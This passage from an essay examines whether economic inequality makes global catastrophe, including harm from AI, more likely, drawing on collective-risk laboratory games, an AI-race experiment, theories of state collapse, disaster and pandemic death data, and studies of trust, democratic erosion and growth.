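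But a tool that helps beginners can also reduce the number of beginners an employer needs, which may be why the experiment and the payroll data seem to conflict. Use of AI is also uneven. In a Federal Reserve survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school degree or less. Even if pay became more equal among workers, workers as a group could receive a smaller share of national income. Barr thinks much depends on competition between AI companies, and notes that companies with the best AI can use it to build even better AI, which could make their lead unusually hard to close.

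Visible inequality might also lead voters to slow AI down, which would interrupt the loop before the public lost its influence. Reuters, in *Fed's Barr* (2026), reported that a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure helped decide the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption would be false if the backlash were strong enough.

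A backlash would not necessarily make AI safer. Voters angry about electricity bills or lost jobs may demand cheaper power or protection for their own profession, and neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. AI companies can also spend money on politics to resist new rules. Still, a general slowdown would give safety researchers more time, and elected governments are easier to push towards a slowdown while they need workers' votes and taxes.

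Trying to make AI safer by reducing inequality could backfire. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rising prosperity could hide the loss of human influence. Generous payments to displaced workers would relieve hardship and might preserve trust in government, but they could remove the anger that would have led voters to restrain AI. This risk would be smaller if the payments came with a lasting share of control over AI, such as voting rights in the companies that build it.

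## Laboratory games in which unequal groups face a shared disaster

Much of the philosophical case for equality rests on the claim that income gaps make people less cooperative. Comparisons between countries can't easily rule out confounders, but in a laboratory researchers can decide at random who starts with more money. If unequal groups then cooperate less, the cause must be either the inequality or chance. Several teams have tested this with a game in which a group must pool money to avert a disaster.

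### The collective-risk game

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008 as a model of climate negotiations. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then sees what the others paid. Nobody gets this money back. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep what they have left. If it holds less, they lose what they have left with a probability they knew from the start.

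If everyone pays €2 a round, the group reaches the target and each player goes home with €20. A player who pays less keeps more, provided the others make up the difference. But if the others fall short, anything a player has paid is wasted. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, give Milinski's results for three levels of risk:

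| Chance of losing the rest | Expected earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 50% |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0% |

With a 10% risk of disaster, the groups had no financial reason to pay. With a 90% risk, paying was worth five times as much to each player as not paying, but half the groups still failed. All these players started with the same amount, so groups can fail to avert a shared disaster even without inequality.

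### Adding rich and poor players

Tavoni and colleagues added inequality to the version with a 50% risk. They recruited 240 students in Magdeburg and divided them into 40 groups of six. A computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups it took €2 a round from each player, which left each with €34. In the unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the poor players had €28 left and the rich ones €40. Either way, the account held €36 when the players began making their own decisions.

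In half the groups of each kind, players could also announce how much they planned to pay, after round three and again after round seven. These pledges were not binding.

| Groups that reached the target | Equal | Unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Without pledges | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| With pledges | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Tavoni and colleagues conclude that inequality makes success less likely and that communication, in the form of pledges, makes it much more likely. Without pledges, five of ten equal groups and two of ten unequal groups succeeded, but ten groups of each kind are too few to show that inequality matters. If it made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 35% of the time. That figure is about 34% when the groups with pledges are included, of which 12 of 20 equal groups and 8 of 20 unequal groups succeeded in total. The evidence for pledges is somewhat better.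 Thirteen of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without them, a gap that would occur by chance about 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 50% and 20%, researchers would need about 40 groups of each kind.

In the games without pledges, the equal groups that failed had contributed an average of €70, and the unequal groups that failed had contributed €95.50. Many of the equal groups seem to have given up early and gambled on avoiding the disaster, while the unequal groups kept contributing but fell short, losing their contributions and still facing the disaster. Inequality apparently made it harder for players to agree on who should pay, without making them less willing to contribute.

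Rich and poor players had good reason to disagree about who should pay more. If everyone paid €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, a rich player would finish with €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody paid. A poor player would finish with €14, the same as the expected amount if nobody paid. The poor therefore gained from cooperating only if the rich paid more than the poor did. 90% of the poor players agreed that the rich should pay more in these rounds, but only 62% of the rich did.

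Rich players paid more in the unequal groups that succeeded than in those that failed. In the first free round, they gave an average of €3.17 each, compared with €2.06 in the failing groups. By the end, rich and poor players in successful groups had each paid about €20, including what the computer had taken. In failing groups, the rich had paid €12.83 and the poor €18.17.

Tavoni and colleagues infer that early generosity from the rich was decisive. It may well have encouraged the others, but the researchers did not randomly assign generous rich players to groups. A player who pays a lot in round four will probably also pay a lot in round nine, which helps the group whether or not anyone else responds. In a firmer test, the computer would set the first payment that rich players normally choose themselves, making it high in some groups and low in others at random, and the players would then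 choose their later payments.

### Later experiments disagree about success

In *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019) ran a similar game with 85 groups of students in Kiel and Rostock. In the unequal groups, three players started with €48 and three with €32. The researchers expected the equal groups to do best, because equal players have one obvious way to share the cost. Half the players in the equal groups did contribute the obvious €2 in the first round. But 38% of the equal groups reached the target, compared with 57% of the unequal ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

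Waichman and colleagues review two other experiments. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found in 2013 that inequality lowered the success rate, while Brown and Kroll found in 2017 that it did not.

For *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) recruited a broader range of people, 324 visitors aged 11 to 73 at a fair in Barcelona. In the unequal groups, the six players started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. A group that missed the target would have faced a 90% risk of disaster, but every group, equal or unequal, reached it.

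| Experiment | Success with equal money | Success with unequal money |
|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues, no pledges | 50% | 20% |
| Tavoni and colleagues, pledges | 70% | 60% |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | 87% | 62% |
| Brown and Kroll, fixed risk | 60% | 70% |
| Brown and Kroll, risk depends on payments | 25% | 55% |
| Waichman and colleagues | 38% | 57% |
| Vicens and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

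Unequal groups succeeded less often than equal groups in three of these seven comparisons, more often in three, and equally often in one. On a simple average, their success rate was about one percentage point lower. This average is crude because the experiments differ in size and design, but it does not support the idea that unequal groups usually do much worse.

Success rates also vary widely between experiments with equal players. With a 50% risk of disaster, Milinski's equal groups succeeded 10% of the time and Tavoni's 50%, perhaps because the computer's payments gave Tavoni's groups a good start. With a 90% risk, equal groups succeeded 50% of the time in Milinski's laboratory and 100% at the Barcelona fair. The choice of participants and small details of the rules therefore seem to matter at least as much as inequality.

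In the largest of the recent experiments, pairs did succeed less often when their money was unequal. Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, had 558 people play in pairs for 20 rounds with one partner and 20 with another. Each round was a separate game in which the pair earned a reward if their joint payments reached a target. About 90% of attempts succeeded when the partners had equal money. The rate was lower when one partner had two or three times as much as the other, with little difference between those two ratios. It hardly fell when the partners had equal money but one partner's payments counted for more.

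Wang and colleagues think this is because partners with unequal money can plausibly follow either of two rules: pay the same amount, or pay the same share of what they have. With equal money, both rules require the same payments. Pairs also got better with practice, which suggests that part of the problem was learning which rule the other person was following. People would have no chance to practise before a real catastrophe. But the game had no disaster, only a missed bonus, and people may try harder to avoid losing what they already have.

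The rich players had about 1.4 times as much as the poor in Magdeburg and 1.5 times as much in Kiel and Rostock, yet the results pointed in opposite directions, so how the gap arose is a more likely explanation than its size. In Magdeburg, the poor were poor because the computer had already made them pay, so they could reasonably feel that the rich owed the group something. In Kiel and Rostock, players started with different amounts. They could also pay in smaller steps, which made it easier to give in proportion to their money. If this explanation is right, resentment about who has already paid may do more harm than the gap itself.

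### Who pays

The results are more consistent on who bears the cost. In Barcelona, the poorest players gave about 71% of their money and the richest about 47%, although the richest gave twice as much in euros. As a result, inequality within the groups rose from a Gini coefficient of 18 to 35. Among players with €60, those who firmly agreed that contributions should be proportional to wealth gave €2.60 a round, compared with €3.05 for the others.

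Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, found a similar pattern in 60 online groups. Each group had two players with £20 and two with £10, a target of £30, and a 50% risk of disaster if it missed the target. The poor gave 62% of their money and the rich 48%. In a third of the groups, players knew that their starting money depended on their score on an arithmetic task. In another third, they knew that it depended on a lottery, and in the rest they knew that it was one of the two but not which. The shares of groups that reached the target were 75%, 75% and 90% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every group had both rich and poor players, so the experiment can't show whether inequality made success less likely.

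These figures lie between the results of the two rules that Wang and colleagues describe, equal amounts and equal shares. If everyone in the online groups had paid the same amount, the poor would have given 75% of their money and the rich 37.5%. Under equal shares, both would have given 50%. The Barcelona figures also lie between the two, since equal amounts would have taken everything from the poorest and a third from the richest. The players seem to have compromised, though the design of the game probably pushed them towards equal amounts. Online players could pay only £0, £0.75 or £1.50 a round, so a poor player who chose the middle option every time gave up three quarters of their money.

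Before playing, the online participants thought it fair, on average, for rich players to give 37.5% of their money and poor players 40.4%, which would not have been enough to reach the target. Groups succeeded because people gave more than they considered fair, especially the poor, who gave 68% of their money in successful groups and 40% in failing ones. The rich gave 49% in successful groups and 41% in failing ones. Even in pounds, the gap between successful and failing groups was larger for the poor (about £2.80 per player) than for the rich (about £1.80).

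This conflicts with the Magdeburg result, where mainly the rich gave more in successful groups. Among Wang's pairs, most failures happened because the richer partner, or both partners, gave less than half of what they had. Generous early giving by the rich therefore seems to help in some settings, but it doesn't always distinguish successful groups from failed ones. Malthouse and colleagues show that the poor can also save the group, but they become even poorer by doing so. These games last minutes, and poor people who had to do this year after year might eventually refuse.

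Rich players may also face less danger than poor ones. In Burton-Chellew's experiment, groups succeeded considerably less often when the rich were less likely to lose their money. In an experiment by Waichman and colleagues, the rich lost 60% of their remaining money in a disaster and the poor lost 90%. Of these groups, 59% succeeded, close to the 57% for groups in which only the starting money differed. These conflicting results matter more for AI disasters that rich people might expect to survive, such as an engineered pandemic, than for extinction.

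Communication is the most promising remedy. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when the players came from different cultures. Committed free riders ignored the messages, but cooperative players became less likely to give up when their group fell behind. Intermediate targets may also help. Vicens and colleagues describe an experiment in which rich players made up for what poor players had not paid when the group had an intermediate target as well as a final one, although groups reached the final target less often.

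### People playing an AI race

AI developers may gain a great deal by getting ahead of one another, an incentive that is absent from the collective-risk game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) included it in the experiment they report in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired 338 people online and had them act as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at a random moment. The player who was ahead won 100 units of money, and tied players split the prize.

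A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings, depending on the version of the game. Choosing it in half the rounds halved the risk. Counting only the prize, two players who always chose safe development in the 90% version would get 50 units each, while two who always chose unsafe development would get 5 each on average. But a player who always chose safe development against a rival who chose unsafe development would get nothing.

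Participants often chose unsafe development even in the 90% version. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that those who disliked risk in a separate test would play more safely, but neither prediction held. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their rivals. Among players who had just played safe and were level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just played unsafe.

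The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, but the result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those who were behind chose it slightly less often. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment with the new predictions stated in advance.

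The results are still relevant to the models of AI races. People played unsafe even when both would have done better by staying safe, much as the firms modelled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues race even when they expect to lose by it. The copying suggests that one careless developer could make others careless, and perhaps that a visibly careful one could make them more careful. But the experiment provides little evidence about economic inequality, because both players started level and the winner always took the whole prize. A version that gave the loser 40 of the 100 units would test directly whether prize sharing makes people more careful. Also, an unsafe player risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

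### Which decisions about AI resemble these games

According to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski is convinced that the collective-risk game captures the basic interaction at climate negotiations. The game resembles AI development less closely, mainly because it adds up what everyone pays, so five players who pay €24 each can make up for a sixth who pays nothing. If one AI developer releases a system it cannot control, the caution of five others can't make up for it.

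In most of these experiments, players also know exactly how much they have to pay to avert the disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, groups almost always cooperated when they knew the threshold for disaster, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made little difference. Nobody knows how much safety research is enough for advanced AI, so cooperation on AI safety may be much harder than in most of these games, whatever the distribution of wealth.

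The stakes are also different. Players risk a few tens of euros that they have only just received, and in Barcelona they spent an average of 82 seconds making all ten decisions. Heads of government and chief executives have far more to lose, more time to think and other people to answer to. This could make them more careful than the players, or less careful if they fear losing office or market share.

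The most important feature of the game for the claim about economic inequality is that every player controls some of the money needed to prevent the disaster. A poor player who resents the rich can refuse to pay and make the whole group fail. Most people have no comparable power over AI safety, because a few companies and governments make the decisions. The inequality in the game therefore corresponds to inequality among those companies and governments, and the Gini coefficient of American household incomes has no direct counterpart in it.

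Some decisions about AI do have the same structure as these games. Suppose six governments want to set up a joint inspectorate for AI laboratories, and the inspectorate needs at least $120 million a year to be of any use. Each government would like the others to pay, a shortfall would waste the money already spent, and richer members could pay more to make up for poorer ones. Shared safety research by several companies is similar. The experiments suggest that the members would argue over whether to pay equal amounts or equal shares of their wealth, and that public pledges and an early offer from the richest could help them agree.

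A joint promise not to build a certain kind of system is different, because a single defector could undo it. It is closer to the race game, where players mostly responded to their rival's last move. Members would need a way to check whether the others were keeping the promise, and a rich member could not make the group safe by contributing more than its share.

Ordinary income inequality could still affect either agreement through domestic politics. Voters who feel that the rich don't pay their share might oppose spending on an inspectorate, as the poor players in Magdeburg held back contributions when the rich did. But a government collects its contribution through taxes, which individual citizens can't withhold, so resentment would leave the inspectorate short of money only if it changed an election or a budget.

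## Evidence from past societies and from comparisons between countries

Historians and economists can study whole societies that faced real disasters, but unlike in the laboratory games, inequality was not randomly assigned. Much of the historical evidence comes from research on why states collapse. The most ambitious recent work is *Goliath's Curse* (2025) by Luke Kemp, who also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*.

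### Kemp's history of collapse

Kemp calls a society a "Goliath" if one person or group rules it through the ability to inflict violence. According to Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, Kemp thinks three conditions produce such societies. People depend on a resource that is easy to see, steal and store, such as grain. A few people can monopolise the best weapons, as happened with bronze. The rest can't easily move away.

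*The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025) summarizes how societies then decline. Rulers set up institutions that extract wealth from everyone else, which increases inequality. Inequality brings corruption and rivalry among the rich, and these weaken the society until a drought or an invasion brings it down. Kemp sees the drought as only a trigger, which a healthier society would have survived.

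One of Kemp's main examples is Çatalhöyük, a settlement founded about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. For roughly a thousand years, its houses were similar in size. Then the sizes diverged, and economists estimate that the Gini coefficient doubled in three centuries. A few centuries later, the site was empty. Kemp finds similar sequences at other sites, including Cahokia in North America and Jenne-Jeno in Mali.

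Kemp also built the Mortality of States index (MOROS), a large dataset of when states began and ended. Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues used it in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), which applies methods for studying human ageing to 324 states from before 1800. Among these states, the risk of ending rose over the first 200 years and then levelled off. According to Resilience, a second database of 291 societies gave similar results.

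MOROS does not appear to measure inequality, so this finding can't show that inequality caused the ageing. Growing inequality would fit the pattern, but so would exhausted soil or mounting debt. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Kemp works, says the index now covers more than 440 states and warns that many of them did not end in disaster. In one version of the data, a state ends when it loses its independence for more than 25 years, so a kingdom that peacefully joined a neighbour counts the same as one that was destroyed.

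The evidence that inequality rose before collapse comes instead from individual sites, where archaeologists infer inequality from house sizes, grave goods, monuments and the large pots used for feasts. These signs can be misleading. *The mismeasure of human history* compares Iroquoian societies with those of the Pacific Northwest Coast, which might look similar if judged by house size. But women's collectives managed household wealth among the Iroquoians, while the Northwest Coast had nobles, commoners and hereditary slaves.

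### Theories of elites and commoners

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, has a more specific theory of how inequality destabilises states. When labour is plentiful, wages stagnate and more income goes to the rich. The number of wealthy and educated people grows while the number of powerful positions stays the same. If 120 people compete for 100 offices, 20 miss out. If 200 compete, 100 miss out, so increasing the number of candidates by two thirds multiplies the number of losers by five. Some of the losers have the money and connections to lead a rebellion, and people whose wages are falling become their followers.

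In 2010 Turchin predicted that political instability in the United States would increase over the next decade and peak around 2020. The attack on the Capitol in January 2021 fits that forecast, but one correct forecast about one country is weak support for a theory about all countries.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* tests a version of the theory in a computer simulation of the Old World. About 30% of the simulated states, including all the largest empires, collapse because they run out of positions for their elites. Neighbouring states annex the rest. A more equal state might be safer from its own elites but more exposed to its rivals, because, as Jehn points out, empires that extracted less from their people could support only smaller armies.

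The HANDY model ("human and nature dynamics"), which Safa Motesharrei and two colleagues published in 2014, leaves out rivals altogether. Commoners produce wealth from a natural resource that regrows, while elites only consume it. An elite member's full ration is κ times a commoner's, and when wealth runs short everyone receives the same fraction f of their full ration. In the standard settings, births are 3% of each group a year. Deaths are 1% for people with enough to eat and rise to 7% for people with nothing. The number of commoners is therefore steady when

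1% + 6% × (1 − f) = 3%, which gives f = 2/3.

If κ is 10, an elite member still receives 6.7 times what a commoner needs to avoid famine. The elite's death rate stays at 1%, so the elite grows by 2% a year and becomes about fifty times larger in two centuries. Eventually it consumes so much that the commoners starve, leaving nobody to feed the elite.

This collapse follows almost directly from the assumptions. If both groups have the same birth rate, any elite that eats better than the commoners will outgrow them. Real elites can have fewer children, lose their fortunes or do useful work. Equal societies also collapse in the model if they use up the natural resource too quickly. Truthout's *Why Our Sky Sometimes Does Start Falling* presented the paper as a warning about today's global order. But the model has no technology, trade or government, and it was not fitted to any historical society.

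*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions that either accept the existing order or rebel at a loss to themselves. In the model, mild discontent does little harm, but once political inequality has built up enough, a small grievance can bring down the state. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test this, so they checked only how far the result depended on their assumptions. Like Turchin's theory, their model describes how a government falls, which has happened many times without endangering humanity.

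### Why inequality is high before a collapse

Wismayer reports that signs of inequality increased before almost every decline or collapse Kemp studied. This would be strong evidence of a link only if inequality rose less often in societies that did not collapse. For example, if inequality was rising before 90 of 100 collapses and also in 90 of 100 ordinary centuries, seeing it rise would not help a historian predict a collapse.

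In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that inequality tends to grow in stable times and that only mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague have reduced it substantially. The Black Death, for example, killed so many workers that the survivors could demand higher wages. If Scheidel is right, inequality will usually be high before a catastrophe, even one it did not cause, such as an asteroid impact.

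Kemp cites and accepts Scheidel's pattern, according to *Cursed by inequality*, the Fairness Foundation's account of a talk he gave in October 2025. Both men could be right, since inequality might weaken a society and its collapse might then reduce inequality. But the same sequence of rise, collapse and levelling would appear if only Scheidel were right.

In the same talk, Kemp cited a review that found inequality in 28 pre-modern states averaged 77% of the highest level possible. Inequality has a limit because the poor need enough to stay alive. If average income is twice subsistence and a tiny elite takes everything above subsistence, the Gini coefficient is 50, and 77% of that is about 38. This finding makes the problem worse because, if most pre-modern states were this close to the limit, inequality can't easily explain why some lasted for centuries and others fell within decades.

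The surviving evidence may also be biased towards Kemp's thesis. Palaces and stone monuments last, while most of ordinary people's possessions rot. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes that Kemp is aware that 99.99% of people from these millennia are missing from the record. An egalitarian village that failed may have left nothing to find. Archaeologists would then know about far more collapses of unequal societies than of egalitarian ones, even if both were equally fragile.

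A better test compares societies that suffered the same kind of shock, which avoids the problem of looking only at collapses. Jehn cites studies by the archaeologist Peter Peregrine, who found that societies with broader political participation adapted better to climate disasters and epidemics. However, these findings concern political participation rather than economic equality.

### The end of a state and the end of humanity

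None of the collapses in Kemp's data came close to ending humanity, and he thinks many of them improved ordinary people's lives. By the end of the Western Roman Empire, people in its territory were eight centimetres shorter than earlier trends predicted, and heights rose again after it fell. Kemp attributes the shorter heights to exploitation, but other researchers attribute them to diseases that spread through crowded cities and long-distance trade. Whichever is right, people worried about extinction can't simply treat such collapses as smaller versions of it.

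The worst losses of life that Jehn describes came when empires were expanding. After Europeans arrived in the Americas, Australia and Hawaii, disease and conquest killed up to 90% of the population. If that pattern holds, a new power with a large technological advantage may be more dangerous than an old, unequal one that is collapsing.

Modern states have also been hard to destroy. Jehn argues that none has collapsed permanently since decolonisation, partly because other countries usually step in. Kemp and Jehn expect that a collapse today would be global and far deadlier because of nuclear weapons and worldwide supply chains. This is plausible, but the ancient cases can't confirm a judgement about such new conditions.

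The Soviet Union is a more direct test, because its incomes were fairly equal and it had the means to kill a large part of humanity. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2018) estimate in *From Soviets to Oligarchs* that the richest tenth received about 20% to 25% of Soviet income, compared with 45% to 50% before the revolution and again after communism fell. Yet the Soviet Union had about 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, more than the United States ever had. It also expanded a secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

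The United States, which was more unequal than the Soviet Union, renounced biological weapons in 1969. South Africa, among the most unequal countries in the world, built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Russia's nuclear arsenal shrank to a fraction of its size as inequality rose sharply after 1991. These cases are not good evidence that inequality leads countries to disarm, because Russia's reductions followed the end of the Cold War and South Africa dismantled its bombs when its white government was preparing to give up power.

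These cases show that a small income gap does not keep a state from building catastrophic weapons or handling them carelessly. Less inequality could still help if other things stayed the same. Soviet citizens had incomes similar to one another's, but they had hardly any say over their government and no free press to report on Sverdlovsk. Rivalry and secrecy seem to have contributed much more to the danger than income inequality did, and both are present in AI development.

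### Deaths in disasters and pandemics

Countries provide many more cases and better statistics than empires do, but most of these statistics concern only one part of a catastrophe. Arnscheidt and colleagues distinguish a hazard, such as an earthquake, from vulnerability, which is how badly people suffer when it strikes. Inequality can't cause an earthquake, so a link between inequality and earthquake deaths is evidence only about vulnerability.

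Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, compared deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries had about as many disasters as poorer ones but lost fewer people. Kahn estimated that if average income in a country of 100 million people rose from $2,000 to $14,000, the country would have about 760 fewer deaths a year. After accounting for income and geography, Kahn also found fewer deaths in democracies and in countries with less income inequality.

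In *Earthquake Fatalities*, Anbarci, Escaleras and Register (2005) found a similar pattern across 269 large earthquakes between 1960 and 2002. They suggest that in very unequal countries, rich and poor can't agree on who should pay for safer buildings, and the rich protect only themselves. This resembles the dispute over who should pay in the collective-risk games. But unequal countries may also have weaker governments for historical reasons, and weak government would lead to both badly enforced building codes and large income gaps.

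In *Breaking the Inequality-Pandemic Cycle* (2025), the Global Council on Inequality, AIDS and Pandemics made the stronger claim that inequality makes pandemics deadlier and longer, and that pandemics then increase inequality. The council, which the United Nations' AIDS agency convened, points out that more unequal countries had higher death rates from both COVID-19 and AIDS. Obvious mechanisms include crowded housing, jobs that people can't do from home, and clinics that poor people can't afford. The correlation still calls for caution, because earlier epidemics may have caused some of today's inequality.

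The data on trust, which researchers often expect to explain part of the link, are mixed. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and found fewer infections where people had more trust in each other and in their government. If the association were causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%.

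*The trouble with trust* (Elgar, Stefaniak and Wohl, 2020) looked at deaths in 84 countries during the first weeks of the pandemic. Unequal countries had more deaths, and countries where people had confidence in state institutions had fewer. But countries where people trusted each other had more deaths, perhaps because people there met more often. The two studies cover different periods and outcomes, so both could be correct, but trust between people evidently doesn't reduce deaths in every phase of a disaster.

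### Trust and polarisation

*Meltdown of trust in weakly governed economies* (Polasky, Scheffer and Anderies, 2025) describes how elite capture could erode the trust that the philosophical case for equality depends on. Its examples include Scandinavian countries that have kept trust high.

People in more equal countries tend to trust each other more, but the trust may have come first. Bergh and Bjørnskov (2014), in *Trust, Welfare States and Income Equality*, tried to determine statistically whether trust leads to equality or the reverse. They found that trust makes countries more equal, probably because trusting people are more willing to pay for a welfare state, but they found no effect of equality on trust. If they are right, a government that narrowed the income gap should not expect its citizens to become more trusting.

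By contrast, Barone and Mocetti (2016) followed countries over time in *Inequality and Trust* and found that rising inequality reduced trust in developed countries but not in poorer ones. This result is more relevant to Schmidt and Juijn's proposal, which concerns rich countries. Both studies rely on statistical assumptions that are hard to check, and the question remains open.

The evidence on polarisation has a similar weakness. In *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?*, Bonica, McCarty and colleagues (2013) show that the income share of the richest Americans and the distance between the parties in Congress moved together for about a century. Both declined towards the middle of the twentieth century and rose from the 1970s. Although the data cover a long period, each series has only one large change of direction, so many explanations would fit equally well. Union membership and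 immigration, for example, also changed direction or pace during the century.

Bonica and colleagues think polarisation also increases inequality, because a divided Congress passes fewer laws and so doesn't raise the minimum wage or adjust taxes as the economy changes. For AI, the gridlock matters more than its cause, because it would also keep a legislature from regulating AI companies.

### The erosion of democracy

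Researchers have better evidence that inequality endangers democracy. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) studied 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020. They counted a democracy as eroding if an elected leader weakened the courts or legislature and also the checks from voters, journalists and civil society. They found 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

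They then estimated the probability that a country was eroding in a given year from its Gini coefficient after taxes and transfers.

| Country | Gini coefficient | Estimated probability of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 26.4 | 4% |
| United States | 38.4 | 8.4% |
| South Africa | highest in the sample | 31% |

Democracy Without Borders repeats a figure from the charity Oxfam that unequal countries are up to seven times more likely to experience democratic erosion. In these estimates, the ratio is that large only between extremes such as South Africa and Sweden. A realistic reform would make a much smaller difference. Each Gini point raises the odds of erosion by about 7% in the model, so a two-point cut in the United States would lower the probability from 8.4% to about 7.4%.

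Inequality remained a significant predictor of democratic erosion when Rau and Stokes accounted for average income, the year, the age of the democracy, polarisation and the quality of the bureaucracy. The result also held with Gini data from four sources and with measures of wealth inequality. The share of wealth owned by the top 1% predicted erosion slightly better than any other measure.

Reverse causation is less of a problem here than in most of this research, because some leaders who undermined democracy, including Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, also reduced inequality. That would make the link between inequality and democratic erosion look weaker than it is. Rau and Stokes also found the link when they looked at changes in inequality within the same country. This removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its colonial history.

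That check can use only data from countries that were eroding in some years and not in others, and there were at most 22 of these. Something else that changed over the same years, such as the loss of factory jobs, could also have both increased inequality and helped populist leaders. Based on this study, inequality quite likely contributes to democratic erosion, but the effect could easily be half or twice the estimate.

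### Growth

Whether equality would speed up or slow down growth was one of the uncertain links in Schmidt and Juijn's argument. Cingano (2014), *Trends in Income Inequality and its Impact on Economic Growth*, is a standard source for the optimistic view that equality speeds it up. Using about 30 years of data from rich OECD countries, Cingano found that inequality reduces later growth. A rise of three Gini points would lower growth by about 0.35 percentage points a year, a cumulative loss of 8.5% of GDP after 25 years.

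Cingano found that growth suffers when poor households fall behind the rest, but found no evidence that it suffers when the richest pull away. He suggests that poor families invest less in education as the gap widens. A school programme and a tax on billionaires could therefore have very different effects on growth, even if they lowered the Gini coefficient by the same amount.

Later work has made the finding less certain. *Weak Instruments in Growth Regressions* (Kraay, 2015) re-examined four studies that used past changes in inequality to isolate its effect on growth, and showed that past changes predict later ones too poorly for this purpose. Under a more suitable test, the results were compatible with a large positive effect, a large negative effect or none. The studies therefore leave open whether greater equality would speed up growth, which matters to anyone who thinks faster growth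 is dangerous because it brings advanced AI sooner.

### Jehn's two pathways

*Inequality's contribution to global catastrophic risk*, a 2026 review by Florian Jehn and co-authors, combines research on past collapses and modern countries. It concludes that inequality is a risk factor for global catastrophe and that redistribution is necessary to avoid the worst outcomes. When Jehn (2026) announced the review, he said that inequality destroys trust and information sharing, which makes it harder for people to act together. He said it also weakens democracies, which, according to the review, prevent and manage catastrophes better than other governments.

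The steps in these pathways have very different support.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Inequality reduces trust | Correlations between countries, with disagreement about which causes which |
| Low trust makes disasters worse | Infection data from 177 countries, partly contradicted by early COVID-19 deaths |
| Inequality weakens democracy | Rau and Stokes, with many controls but only 23 periods of erosion |
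| Democracies lose fewer people in disasters | Kahn's data on deaths, mostly from local disasters |
| Democracies do more to prevent global catastrophes | Mainly which hazards governments list in official documents |
| Inequality makes a global catastrophe more likely | Inference from the other steps |

Of the steps with any data behind them, the fifth is the weakest. *Democratic Resilience*, an earlier essay by Jehn, points out that various democracies include global hazards in their national risk assessments. But some of them mention a hazard only in passing, and a government can describe a danger accurately without spending anything to prevent it. Autocracies may also keep their assessments secret, which would make democracies look better prepared than they are.

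Democracies have also created some of the hazards. The United States was a democracy when it built the first nuclear weapons, and many of the leading AI companies are American. Voters may protect themselves well against floods and epidemics because they have seen the harm these cause. Neither voters nor officials have experienced an AI catastrophe, so democracies that manage familiar disasters well may not manage this one well.

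A pathway with several uncertain steps is also less likely to be real than any one of its steps. If a pathway had three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of being real, the whole pathway would have about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A second pathway raises the overall chance, but by less than if the two were independent, because both depend partly on how people behave when they think their society is unfair. The review makes a reasonable case that inequality is a risk factor for catastrophe in general, but its conclusion that redistribution is *necessary* to avoid the worst outcomes goes much further than the evidence.

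### A hazard made by a few actors

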